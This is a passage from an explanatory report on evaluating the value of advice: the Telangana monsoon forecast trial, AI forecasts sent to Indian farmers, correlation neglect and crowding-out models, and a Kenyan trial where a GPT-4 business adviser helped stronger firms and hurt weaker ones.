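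In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, the share of warnings that people obey equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn. If the boy starts to warn at 10%, the villagers respond to 10% of his warnings. They also assumed that every probability from 0 to 100% comes up equally often. Under these assumptions, the best threshold for the village is about 59%. Warning at that level saves the village about 42% of what it would save if the boy warned at 10% and everyone always responded. Warning at 10% achieves only a tenth of that full saving, because the villagers ignore 90% of the warnings.

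When protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss, the best threshold in this model is 58%. The UK's severe weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings, which looks far too high by the standard rule. Roulston and Smith suggested that imperfect compliance might justify a threshold that high.

Their result depends heavily on how people respond to false alarms, which they described as poorly understood. In a version of the model where high probabilities are rare and people obey only near-certain warnings, choosing the best threshold reduces costs by less than 5%. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* presents a newer framework that also accounts for users who lose trust after repeated false alarms, and applies it to forecasts for cities.

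An assistant that sends nearly everyone to a doctor could run into the same problem. Someone who has gone three times and had nothing wrong may not go the fourth time. Recommending a visit only when the risk is higher might restore that person's trust, but it would withhold warnings from users who would have acted on a 10% risk. Stating the probability seems better, partly because someone told "10%" has less reason to feel misled when nothing is wrong.

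### When the advice repeats what the person already knows

Someone can trust advice and follow it conscientiously but still end up worse off. Amin and colleagues explain how by splitting the effect of advice into two parts. When decisions are estimates and the loss is the squared error, they proved that

$$\text{realized gain} = \text{marginal value of the AI's information} - \text{cost of misuse}$$

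The marginal value is what the person would gain by combining the AI's information with her own in the best possible way. The loss from misuse is the average squared distance between her estimate and the best one she could have made with both. If this loss exceeds the marginal value, she would do better without the AI.

Amin and colleagues focus on correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they rely on the same evidence. Suppose a café owner is estimating how many customers a new branch would attract. She has ten equally reliable clues, counting her general experience as one. An AI bases its estimate on four clues, three of which she already has.

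If she averages her own ten clues, her expected squared error is 1/10 of the error from a single clue. If she added the AI's one new clue correctly, it would fall to 1/11, an improvement of 9%. Instead, she treats the AI's estimate as four new clues, so she counts the three shared ones twice. Her expected squared error is then 20/196 of the single-clue error, about 2% worse than without the advice.

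A stronger AI can help her even if she still counts the shared clues twice. If it had eight clues, six of which she already had, her squared error would be about 7% lower than without it. In this model, advice always helps if she already has fewer than half of the AI's clues. Above half, a weak AI makes her worse off, and the more the clues overlap, the stronger the AI has to be before it helps. If she never stops double counting, a strong enough AI will do better alone than she does with its help.

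When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her brother, its information probably overlaps heavily with hers. The chatbot may know a lot about family conflict, but everything it knows about this quarrel comes from her. If it repeats her account in better prose and she takes this as a second opinion, she is counting her own evidence twice. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what people miss. A chatbot could also point out which parts of its answer rest only on what the user told it.

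### When the advice replaces the person's own checking

Advice also affects how much people find out for themselves. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who understands the advice perfectly and then decides how much more information to gather. They measure decision quality by the payoff of her final action, before subtracting the cost of gathering that information.

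In their main example, a doctor decides whether to treat each patient. Treatment is worth 3 to the 10% of patients who have a severe illness, 1 to the 30% who have a mild one, and −3 to the other 60%, who have a condition that makes treatment dangerous. Without an AI, the doctor runs tests that cost an average of 0.244 per patient, and her decisions are worth an average of 0.364.

Now she gets an AI that identifies every severe case without error. She treats those patients, which is worth an average of 0.3 across all patients. Further tests on the rest could only help her find mild cases, which aren't worth enough to justify the cost of testing. So she stops testing and treats none of them. The quality of her decisions falls 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300, although the AI never made a mistake and she never misread it.

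With the effort of testing subtracted, the doctor's own result rises from 0.120 to 0.300. Whether the AI did any harm depends on who bears the effort of testing and who lives with the decision. Here the doctor saves the effort, and patients with a mild illness miss out on treatment. A café owner who skips her own market research both saves the effort and lives with the consequences, so the right figure for her is the one with effort subtracted. Advice can lower that figure too, under some assumptions about the effort of gathering information.

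Chen and colleagues proved that this kind of loss can't happen when there are only two possible states, such as a branch that would succeed or fail. Advice can then only make success look more or less likely. With three states, advice can settle one question, such as whether the illness is severe, and leave too little reason to investigate another, which is why the doctor stopped testing. The proof covers any number of actions, but not people who overtrust the advice, who could stop checking too early even with two states.

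Making the advice more informative can at first increase the loss. Suppose the AI initially works for only a few of the doctor's patients, and she knows which ones. As it covers more of them, the quality of her decisions falls steadily from 0.364 to 0.300. If the developer then extends the AI to identify the exact condition of a growing share of patients, until it does so for all of them, quality rises to 0.6. The AI becomes more informative in Blackwell's sense at every step. Chen and colleagues showed that such a path exists whenever some advice lowers decision quality, and that advice which is easier to interpret can also lower it.

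Neither Chen and colleagues nor Amin and colleagues measured how often these losses occur in practice. Measuring that would require recording what people know before they ask and what they do to check the answer. Chen and colleagues recommend tracking follow-up tests, searches and reviews of records alongside final decisions. Chatbot users do much of this checking outside the conversation, so evaluators would have to ask them what else they read and whom else they consulted. Evaluators would then compare their answers with those of people who had no chatbot.

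## Field trials of weather forecasts for farmers

Economists have probably come closest to recording all of this in studies of weather forecasts for farmers. Farmers have to commit money before they know the weather, and everyone can see later whether the forecast was right. Researchers can also give a forecast to some villages and withhold it from others.

### Raisins, and what happens when everyone has the forecast

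The early studies calculated the value of forecasts without running trials. Lester Lave (1963), in *The Value of Better Weather Information to the Raisin Industry*, considered Californian growers who dry their grapes in the open, where rain can ruin them. He worked out the value of information much as in the café example and found that a good forecast would be worth a lot to a single grower. But it could lower the profits of the industry as a whole, because growers would save more of the crop and people won't buy many more raisins unless the price falls sharply.

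Suppose a forecast lets a grower sell 10% more raisins at no extra cost. If only she has it, the price stays the same and her revenue rises by 10%. If every grower has it, the supply of raisins rises by 10%. If each extra 1% of supply lowers the price by 2%, the price falls by 20% and each grower's revenue falls by 12%, because 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. Still, no grower would gain by ignoring the forecast, since her own crop hardly affects the price.

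Buyers gain more than growers lose. For every $100 of former sales, growers lose $12, while buyers pay $20 less for the raisins they used to buy and get about $1 of benefit from the extra ones. In Hirshleifer's corn example, information only moved wealth from one person to another. Here the forecast also saves raisins, but the benefit goes to buyers rather than to the growers who use it.

A trial that gives a forecast to a few farmers in each village can't detect this effect, because they grow too little to move the price. The trial measures what the forecast is worth to a farmer when most others don't have it.

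### The Telangana trial

Farmers in Telangana, a state in southern India, decide what to plant and how much land to use before the summer monsoon arrives. Its arrival date has a standard deviation of about 20 days. An early monsoon means a longer growing season, so farmers who expect one have reason to plant more land and grow more cash crops such as cotton. The widely available long-range forecast of the monsoon's onset covered Kerala, near India's southern tip, but the onset date there is almost no help in predicting the date elsewhere. According to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, farmers would hear that the monsoon had reached the tip and often wait to act until it reached them. By then it can be too late to change crops.

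Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, tested a forecast from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that predicts the local onset of the monsoon about 40 days ahead. They randomly assigned 250 villages to three groups. In 100 villages, 497 households could buy the forecast at a low price. In 50 villages, 248 households could buy insurance against a late monsoon. The 495 households in the other 100 villages served as a control group. The researchers assigned whole villages, with gaps between them, because neighbors might share the forecast. More than 85% of the households offered the forecast or the insurance bought it.

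In May 2022, interviewers recorded each farmer's prior belief about when the monsoon would arrive. They asked the farmer to spread ten beans over a calendar of roughly two-week periods, putting more beans on the periods when the monsoon seemed more likely to arrive. The interviewers then told the forecast group to expect the first rains between June 11 and 19, then a dry spell, then continuous rain after June 29. They added that the forecast had been within a week of the true date in 37 of the past 50 years, including each of the last ten. They repeated the bean exercise about two weeks later. In November they asked what each household had planted, spent, earned and eaten.

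The forecast turned out to be right. On the second visit, farmers in the control group were wrong about the monsoon's onset by roughly ten days on average. In the forecast villages, the error was 26% smaller, or about seven days. The insurance offer included no weather information and did not change farmers' beliefs, so the visits alone did not make farmers better at predicting the monsoon.

### Why the average hid the effect on investment

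The forecast was for the monsoon to arrive at about the average time. This was bad news for farmers who had expected it early and good news for those who had expected it late, while the rest learned little. Burlig and colleagues therefore grouped farmers by when they had expected the monsoon and compared each group with control farmers who had expected the same. Their investment index combines land, cash crops and spending on inputs such as seed, fertilizer and labor.

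| What farmers had expected | Share of forecast group | Land planted | Spending | Investment index | Farm profit | Economic well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | 37% | −22% | −9% | −0.08 SD | −$401 | +0.14 SD |
| Average monsoon | 44% | −3% | −4% | +0.03 SD | −$119 | 0.00 SD |
| Late monsoon | 19% | +21% | +31% | +0.31 SD | −$65 | +0.05 SD |
| All farmers | 100% | −6% | +2% | +0.04 SD | −$213 | +0.06 SD |

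The rise of 0.31 SD among farmers who had expected a late monsoon is very unlikely to be due to chance. The fall of 0.08 SD among those who had expected an early one could easily be due to chance, although their 22% cut in land probably isn't. The difference between the two groups is the clearest result in the trial (p < 0.001).

Burlig and colleagues found an average effect on investment of 0.04 SD across all farmers, which they could not distinguish from zero. With the forecast, pessimistic farmers invested more and optimistic ones seem to have invested less, so the two changes largely cancelled out. A researcher who had recorded only average investment and average farm profit might have concluded that the forecast was useless, or even harmful. The average effect also depends on the year's forecast. A forecast of an early monsoon would have been good news for nearly every farmer, and average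 investment would probably have risen.

Burlig and colleagues originally planned to split farmers into two groups. They changed to three because about 40% of farmers had expected the monsoon within the forecast window, so the forecast was neither good nor bad news for them. Changing a plan like this gives researchers some freedom to find the pattern they want, but the same pattern appeared when they used each farmer's expected date instead of groups.

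Farmers who had expected an early monsoon invested 0.24 standard deviations more when they had insurance, but those who had expected a late one did not. The forecast changed farmers' beliefs, whereas insurance made it safer for them to act on the beliefs they already had, even when those were too optimistic.

### Why farm profit was a poor measure

If farmers had good reason to invest more, we would expect those who did to earn more. But heavy floods hit parts of Telangana in early July, and farmers who had planted more had more to lose. Among farmers who had expected a late monsoon, the estimated effect on farm profit was −$65, but the data are consistent with anything from a decrease of about $740 to an increase of about $610. The average control farmer earned $971.

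Burlig and colleagues also looked only at the 46% of farmers who reported no losses from floods or storms. In this group, the forecast raised profits by about $500 for farmers who had expected a late monsoon and lowered them by about $340 for those who had expected an early one. This fits the investment results better, but each figure is smaller than its standard error, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Excluding farmers who reported losses may also make the groups being compared less alike, because farmers who plant more are more likely to have a loss to report.

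A larger trial would not have solved the problem. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, point out that a flood hits many farmers in a trial at once, so one season provides only one sample of the weather, however many farmers take part. A forecast can also help a farmer while lowering profit. For example, a cautious farmer who learns that a dry spell is likely may buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less on average, but be better off because it avoids the risk of losing everything.

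The same limitation applies to the trial's positive results. The forecast was right in 2022, but in tests on past years it was right only 73% of the time. Nobody has measured how much harm a wrong forecast does, but if it did as much harm as this one did good, the average effect on well-being over many years would be about 0.03 SD, half of what the trial found.

### When good advice is to invest less

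The well-being index combines food and other consumption, assets, livestock, and savings minus debts. It rose by 0.06 SD on average, about half the effect that a separate study found for access to irrigation in Rwanda. The clearest increase was in food consumption, which rose by 7%, or 87 cents per person a month.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on investment. The p-value for the index was 0.048, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. The p-value for food was 0.040, but with five separate outcomes, chance would produce at least one result that strong nearly one time in five. After Burlig and colleagues adjusted for this, the food result was no longer statistically significant.

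Well-being rose most among the farmers who had expected an early monsoon. They learned from the forecast that the season would be worse than they thought, and they planted less. In principle, this could make a family better off, because money not put into a poor season can buy food, pay off debts or go into a shop. These farmers did seem to do more business off the farm, but the estimated gain in business profit was $80, far less than the estimated $401 fall in farm profit. So it isn't clear where the improvement came from, and some of it may be chance.

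Whatever the explanation, an evaluator who counted hectares planted or fertilizer bought as signs of success would have scored the forecast as a failure for these farmers. In the café example, all the gain over what the owners would have done without advice came from telling some of them not to open a branch.

### Inaccurate forecasts and short-range ones

Forecasts can fail to help farmers because the information is poor, as with India's official forecast of total monsoon rainfall. Mark Rosenzweig and Christopher Udry studied this forecast in *Assessing the benefits of long-run weather forecasting for the rural poor* (2019). Instead of running a trial, they followed the same farmers over time and compared what each did after different forecasts. They found that farmers respond to forecasts that have real skill, but that the official forecast had remarkably little skill in much of India.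 *The value of forecasts*, a trial plan by Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2022), cites the same work for the finding that in much of the country the official forecasts were negatively correlated with the rain that fell, which means that a farmer who trusted them would have done better without a forecast.

Rosenzweig and Udry argued that accurate long-range forecasts could bring very large gains. Their method can cover several seasons, which the Telangana trial could not. However, other things that change from year to year could also explain their results, and random assignment rules out such explanations.

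Aitken and colleagues proved that if farmers change their decisions because of a forecast, some of them must be better off in expectation. They recommend measuring changes in decisions rather than profits, which are noisier. But the proof assumes that the forecast is calibrated and accounts for what farmers already know, and that farmers understand it. If any of these assumptions is false, a changed decision may be a worse one.

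Short-range forecasts support smaller decisions. Jess Rudder and Davide Viviano ran a trial in Pakistan in which farmers received rain forecasts by phone. The Innovation Commission (2025), a body based at the University of Chicago, reports that these farmers were less likely to irrigate or apply pesticide when heavy rain was forecast. This result is easy to interpret because irrigating just before a downpour is wasteful for nearly everyone, whereas the right amount of cotton to plant differs from farmer to farmer. The commission counts six rigorous randomized trials of forecasts, and farmers changed their behavior in five.

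Phone messages are easy to pass on, so a control group may receive them too. In their trial registration, *Bundling Weather Forecasts and Agronomic Advisory for Farmers in Pakistan*, Rudder and Viviano (2023) planned to vary the share of farmers in each community who got the messages. If farmers without messages behave differently where most of their neighbors get them, the information is probably spreading. Burlig and colleagues surveyed farmers who weren't given the forecast but lived in villages where others were, and found no sign that it had changed their beliefs.

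### AI forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the local monsoon onset to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The weekly text messages gave probabilities so that a family living off one field could respond to the same risk differently from a family with a second income.

Aitken and colleagues, who built the forecasts, chose their baseline with unusual care. Forecasters often compare a new model with the historical pattern of onset dates. For one area in southern India, that pattern gives a 9% chance that the monsoon will arrive in the week after June 26. If it hasn't arrived by June 26, which a farmer would already know, the chance is 42%. A model that predicted 42% would look far better than the historical pattern but give the farmer no new information.

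Against this stricter baseline, forecasts from the AI weather models alone were not good enough to send out for periods beyond a week, so Aitken and colleagues combined two of the models with the statistical model of what farmers already know. For the week ahead, the combined forecast's Brier score was about 25% better than that of the historical pattern, but only about 15% better than that of the stricter baseline. The system also did well in 2025. The monsoon reached the mainland eight days early that year and then stalled for more than two weeks, so a farmer who planted on the news of its early arrival could have lost the crop.

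We know much less about what farmers did with the forecasts. Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025) reports phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar in which 31–52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions. The surveys had no control group, and farmers change their plans every year anyway. In the Telangana trial, 57% of the control group planted a different mix of crops from the year before.

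There was also a randomized comparison in the state of Odisha. PxD, a nonprofit that delivers advice to farmers by phone, describes it in *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*. Farmers in 57 areas got the forecast by voice call and text message, and farmers in 61 others got only the text. The registry entry lists the study as completed but contains no results. Since both groups got the forecast, the comparison can show only the effect of adding the calls.

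PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that in a 2024 pilot, which used older kinds of forecast, 90% of farmers found the forecasts useful for planting decisions and 89% wanted more. PxD's *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024* explains that the pilot's organizers sent the onset forecast to 30% of farmers in some sub-districts and 90% in others, and interviewed about 2,500 farmers around harvest time. Comparing the two kinds of sub-district could show whether the forecast is worth less to each farmer when most of the others have it, as in Lave's raisin market. PxD has posted no results for this study either.

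Governments and funders have expanded forecast programs without waiting for further trial results. *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that in May 2026 India's weather service launched an AI system that issues monsoon onset forecasts every Wednesday for 3,196 local areas in 15 states and one union territory. In September, the OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announced $60 million to help bring AI forecasts of weather and crop disease to 100 million farmers over three years. The foundation reasonably cites the Telangana and Pakistan trials as evidence, but those trials tested other forecasts, and neither tested the effects of giving forecasts to millions of farmers.

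*How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a World Bank finding that AI forecasts enabled farmers to save up to $560. The Deccan Chronicle describes the underlying research as covering nearly 250 villages in two districts, the same two as in Burlig and colleagues' Telangana trial. If this is the same trial, the forecast was statistical, and Burlig and colleagues don't describe it as AI. They estimated an average effect on savings, net of debt, of $184, which could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.206).

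### What people will pay

Willingness to pay measures the value of advice in money and can include benefits that a survey of crops and profits misses, such as less worry. Burlig and colleagues measured it with a bidding procedure. Each farmer named the most they would pay for the forecast, and the interviewer then revealed a price that the bid could not influence. If the price was no higher than the bid, the farmer bought the forecast at that price, and otherwise there was no sale. Bidding honestly is the best strategy, because a low bid can't reduce the price and might lose a purchase worth making.

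Farmers bid an average of $1.08 for the forecast. The estimated gain in food alone was about $4.60 a month per household, so if that estimate is roughly right, they bid far less than the forecast was worth. Burlig and colleagues suggest that farmers may have expected to hear the forecast from a neighbor for free. Some may also have been short of cash just before planting, or unsure about a forecast they had never used. Bids for insurance support this explanation. They averaged only $1.29, although the insurance paid up to $190 if the monsoon was very late, and 13 of the 25 local rain gauges later triggered a payout.

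People may offer to pay more for a service once they have used it. Ahmad, Gibson and colleagues (2024) gave people in Lahore, Pakistan, forecasts of air pollution. Recipients were then willing to pay 60% of the cost of mobile internet to keep getting them.

Willingness to pay is better evidence than a thumbs up, because the person gives up something to get the advice. But it still depends on what she believes about the advice, and she may overvalue or undervalue it. The café owner who mistook a flatterer for the 80% adviser would have paid up to $13,200 for advice that cost her $6,000 on average. Bids also leave out effects on other people, such as the growers who face a lower price for raisins.

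### What carries over to other advice

The most useful thing the researchers did in the Telangana trial was to record farmers' beliefs in every group before anyone received advice, and use them to predict who should change course and in which direction. Researchers testing advice about jobs need to do the same, because an assistant that talks ten people out of quitting and ten others into it has no effect on the number who quit, even if all 20 are better off.

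This is harder with an assistant. Every farmer heard the same forecast, so prior beliefs alone determined whether it was good or bad news. A chatbot's answer depends on what the user tells it, including her initial leaning. Evaluators can still compare people who had the same leaning, with and without the assistant. They should not group people by the assistant's answer, because the control group received none.

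Like the insurance group, a second group in a trial of AI advice can get something else of value, such as a general guide to the job market. This helps to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of attention. If people are likely to share what they learn, evaluators can assign whole households or workplaces, as Burlig and colleagues assigned villages.

The forecast's track record is much harder to copy. The researchers knew how often the forecast had been right over 50 years before they sent it to anyone, which gave them good reason to treat a changed decision as an improvement. Hardly any AI assistants have such a record for advice on careers or relationships, so when their users change their minds, an evaluator has to find out separately whether the users were right to.

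Like weather forecasts, AI advice can affect whole markets. If an assistant tells one person in a town to train as an electrician, she may earn more, but if it tells thousands of people the same thing, electricians' wages may fall. A trial with a few hundred users spread across the country would not detect that effect.

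## Field studies of forecasts and AI advice for firms

It is hard to judge advice to a firm by its effect on profit, even though profit is already in money and nearly every owner wants more of it. A firm sets prices, hires, borrows and buys stock at the same time, so researchers can rarely trace a change in profit to any one decision. Profits also vary so much from month to month that a useful improvement can go unnoticed.

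### Forecasts and what firms do with them

Japan's government asks large companies every year how fast they expect the economy to grow. Tanaka, Bloom, David and Koga (2020), in *Firm Performance and Macro Forecast Accuracy*, compared 25 years of answers from more than 1,000 firms with the firms' later decisions and performance. Firms that expected faster growth invested and hired more. Firms whose forecasts were too high or too low tended to be less profitable, and those whose forecasts were too high also tended to be less productive.

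A correlation between firms' forecast accuracy and their profits doesn't show what a better forecast would add, because nobody gave the firms one. Well-run firms probably forecast better and also earn more for other reasons. Suppose they earn a profit margin of 8% and are typically wrong about growth by half a percentage point, while badly run firms earn 4% and are typically wrong by 1.5 points. Each point of accuracy then goes with 4 points of margin, even if a perfect forecast wouldn't raise a badly run firm's profits. Comparing each firm with itself in other years removes the effect of lasting differences in management, but a crisis can still make a firm's forecast less accurate and cut its profits in the same year. Economists also publish free growth forecasts, so some firms with large errors may have had good forecasts available and not used them.

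*Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele, 2020) uses the Bank of Italy's quarterly survey of firms, in which the Bank told a randomly chosen group the latest inflation rate. Although the figure was public, receiving it changed managers' expectations. When managers expected higher inflation as a result, their firms raised prices, sought more credit, and cut jobs and investment. While the European Central Bank's interest rates were stuck near zero, the firms raised prices more and did not cut jobs.

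So information caused these decisions, but we don't know whether it improved them. The firms seem to have taken higher inflation as a sign of a weakening economy. Cutting jobs may have protected them if they were right, or lost them sales if they were wrong. Aitken and colleagues' proof that changed decisions leave some people better off assumes that people understand what the information implies, but a furniture maker can't work out how many carpenters to employ from an inflation rate alone.

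### A business adviser on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a trial in Kenya that measured what businesses earned. Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave randomly chosen small business owners access to an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

The researchers recruited owners through Facebook advertisements from May 2023, without mentioning AI. Owners had to complete three surveys before the trial began, which screened out people who didn't run a business or were likely to drop out. The remaining 640 ran food stalls, clothes shops, poultry farms, internet cafés and similar businesses. Their average profit was about 19,550 Kenyan shillings a month, or roughly $120. More than a third already used ChatGPT at least once a week.

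The 322 owners in the AI group could message the adviser on WhatsApp as often as they liked. The researchers instructed it to ask about the business and then offer three to five "actionable, easy-to-implement strategies". Owners could reply with a number to hear more about any of them. The researchers warned owners that the adviser could be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to use. The 318 owners in the control group got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers expected the guides to have little effect, and only one of the 640 owners later mentioned them.

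Over roughly the next two months, owners reported their revenue and profit for the past week and the past month in four surveys, and 97% of them completed all four. In the control group, monthly profits averaged about 25,700 shillings, with a standard deviation of about 27,900. Simply comparing one month's profits in the two groups would have given a typical chance error of about 2,500 shillings, or 10% of the average. The researchers reduced this noise by combining all four measures into one index, pooling the four surveys and adjusting for what each business had earned before.

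### Opposite effects on stronger and weaker businesses

Otis and colleagues found no statistically significant average effect (p = 0.32). The working-paper version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), reports an average effect of 0.05 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so the trial could have missed a modest average gain.

The researchers had planned in advance to compare businesses that started in the top and bottom halves for revenue and profit. The weaker half did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, while the stronger half may have done more than 15% better.

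| | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on revenue and profit | Nearly −10% | Over +15% |
| p-value for that effect | Below 0.005 | 0.07 |
| Average messages sent by those who used the adviser | 18.7 | 15.5 |
| Median messages | 9 | 8 |
| Median pieces of advice received | 15 | 15 |
| Control owners who mentioned discounts or advertising | 41% | 55% |
| Change in that share with the adviser | +12 points | −5 points |
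| Change in the share who mentioned AI when describing their business changes | +2 points | +10 points |

The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain, because a few very successful businesses make profits in the upper half harder to compare. The difference between the halves (over 0.20 SD) is also unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01, or 0.03 after correcting for the two other planned splits, by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT).

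In the Telangana trial, the forecast also led two groups to change in opposite directions, but both changes could have been improvements, whereas in Kenya one group seems to have ended up poorer. By the working paper's estimates, giving the adviser only to the stronger half of the owners would have roughly doubled its average benefit across all 640, from 0.05 to about 0.1 SD.

There are some reasons for caution. The researchers planned four versions of their index but emphasize the two measured in plain shillings. The other two use a scale similar to a logarithm and gave weaker results in the working paper. Otis and colleagues argue, reasonably, that this scale gives too much weight to businesses that report earning nothing. Owners also reported all of the figures themselves, so an adviser that persuades an owner to keep proper accounts could change her reported profit without changing her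 actual profit. Two months is also a short period, so the trial could record what an owner spends on advertising in September but miss the customers it brings in December.

### Did weaker businesses choose worse advice?

Otis and colleagues think the adviser gave both groups a similar mix of good and bad suggestions, and that stronger owners were better at choosing among them and carrying them out. If they are right, the gap between the advice's potential and realized value was large and differed between the groups.

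Several findings support them. The two groups asked questions of similar length on similar topics and received similar amounts of advice. In the working paper, a statistical model could not predict an owner's group from the owner's questions or from the answers. Owners in both groups also seem to have acted on what they read. Words from the adviser's answers appeared more often in an owner's later description of changes to the business, even after the researchers accounted for the words in the owner's own questions.

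The changes differed between weaker and stronger owners. With the adviser, weaker owners became more likely to mention discounts or advertising. Stronger owners used more words that hardly anyone else used, which suggests more specific changes. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* gives the examples of an internet café that started renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

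A discount could hurt a firm's profits. Suppose a shop buys goods for $70 and sells them for $100. If it cuts the price by 10%, its profit on each sale falls from $30 to $20, and it has to sell 50% more to earn the same profit as before.

But discounts and advertising probably explain only part of the loss. The adviser made weaker owners about 12 percentage points more likely to mention them. If those extra owners accounted for the whole 10% average loss, each would have had to lose about 80% of their revenue and profit. Losses that large are hard to believe, though some owners who would have discounted anyway may also have cut prices further because of the adviser.

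Stronger owners in the control group also mentioned discounts or advertising more often than weaker ones did, 55% against 41%. With the adviser, weaker owners mentioned them about as often as stronger ones. The gap in the control group would be odd if these tactics were bad for business in general. Perhaps they suit a shop with healthy margins but hurt one that barely covers its costs. If so, the weaker owners' mistake was to copy tactics that work for other businesses.

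The measure is also rough. It searches for word fragments such as "offer", "free" and "reduc", so an owner who wrote "I now offer haircuts" would count as discounting. The researchers had planned to look for an explanation in survey questions on topics such as management practices and innovation. When those showed no clear pattern, they turned to the owners' messages and descriptions, and an unplanned search like this is more likely to find a pattern by chance. Mentions of the AI are also ambiguous because an owner who had a good month may be more willing to credit it.

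Similar topics and lengths also don't show that the conversations were equally useful. The researchers published two in full. In one, the owner of a weaker business, which sold milk, had lost customers after his supplier's price went up. The adviser's suggestions included giving away a liter with every ten, which would have cut his margin again. He later asked what else to sell and tried yogurt, which didn't work. When he came back, the adviser suggested cheese, a delivery service and milk-based desserts. In the other, the owner of a stronger fast-food business objected that new dishes would raise his prices and that passing travelers give unreliable feedback. The adviser offered cheaper ways to carry out its suggestions, and the owner tried a new special meal before considering a whole new menu.

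Two conversations are weak evidence, but the fast-food owner did more than choose from a list. When he objected, he told the adviser things about his business that it couldn't otherwise have known. A comparison of topics would miss this difference, because it would count both men as asking about new products.

The adviser's instructions may also have contributed. An assistant told to give three to five strategies for every question will rarely recommend changing nothing, even when that is the best advice, as it was for many of the café owners.

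The results so far could mean that weaker owners picked worse suggestions, or that both groups chose equally well and the stronger owners had the money and customers to make new ideas work. A direct test would have experts judge each suggestion for each business without knowing how the business fared, then check whether weaker owners picked worse ones. Another test would randomly give some owners an adviser that asks about margins before it mentions a discount.

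### What usage and ratings would have shown

The adviser seems to have harmed the weaker owners, but a developer could not have seen this from usage figures alone. About 90% of the weaker owners in the AI group asked at least one question, compared with 86% of the stronger ones, and the weaker owners sent slightly more messages on average.

Ratings would probably not have revealed the problem either, although owners in the trial didn't rate the adviser itself. They answered survey questions about the quality and relevance of business advice from all sources. Access to the adviser had no clear effect on either measure, and there was no consistent difference between the two halves.

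The statistical model couldn't distinguish stronger from weaker owners using their chats, so a developer who wanted to protect weaker businesses would have had to ask about their finances. Unprompted mentions of AI differed between the groups, but the weaker owners' silence about AI looks like indifference, and nobody would have guessed from it that their profits had fallen.

### Newer experiments and newer models

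The Kenyan adviser ran on a model that came out in March 2023. *Mapping AI into Production*, a March 2026 working paper by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, who was also a researcher on the Kenyan trial, reports a more recent business experiment. It covered 515 high-growth startups in what Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes as a three-month online accelerator. Some of the startups received information about how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. Compared with the control group, these startups found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times as much revenue.

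The gains in revenue were largest among the top 10% of firms. Average revenue can nearly double this way even if most firms gain nothing. For example, if 100 startups would each have earned $10,000 but five earn $190,000 instead, average revenue is 1.9 times as high. The experiment also tested advice about using AI, not advice from an AI, so it doesn't show whether a better model would have helped the Kenyan owners.

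In 2024 a Chinese shopping platform built AI into the software that sellers use to run their shops. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared small firms that adopted the AI with similar ones that didn't, and estimated that adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%. The smallest firms gained the most in proportion to their size. Weaker firms did better here than in Kenya, possibly because this AI did routine work, such as producing product content, and drew on data from the whole platform, so sellers had less need to judge which ideas suited them. But sellers chose whether to adopt the AI, and those already planning to expand may have been more likely to adopt it. The abstract reports sales, not profits, and discounts can raise sales while lowering profits.

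*Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a much larger comparison, based on JPMorganChase Institute data on 124,000 small businesses. The $47,000 difference was in the first year, and firms at least eight years old saw no gain. As with the Japanese forecasts, regular users may differ from other firms in ways that would have raised their revenue anyway.

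A randomized study, *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), tested help from an AI more directly. Students who practiced with an AI system scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for those who didn't (p = 0.047). Only 52 students took part, 16 of them in the control group. The score measures the quality of the written plan, which an AI can improve without making the business more likely to succeed.

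None of these studies randomly gave firms advice from a current model and measured their profits, so we don't know whether the losses in Kenya would happen again. Better models could help weaker owners a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the advice improves. Suppose three of an adviser's five suggestions would raise profits by 10% and the other two would lower them by 15%. An owner who picks one at random gains nothing on average, while an owner who can tell good from bad gains 10%. If a newer model replaces the two harmful suggestions with harmless ones, the random picker gains 6% on average and the skilled owner still gains 10%. If it instead keeps the harmful suggestions but improves one of the good ones to raise profits by 30%, the random picker gains 4% on average and the skilled owner gains 30%.

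Helping owners use the adviser may matter as much as the model. David Holtz, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, told Columbia Business School that adding human coaches might help owners use the advice well. He also said that the adviser was "just a few tweaks away" from something likely to benefit the overwhelming majority of people. That is possible, since the adviser cost only a few dollars per owner, which leaves money for coaches, but nobody has yet shown which tweaks would work.

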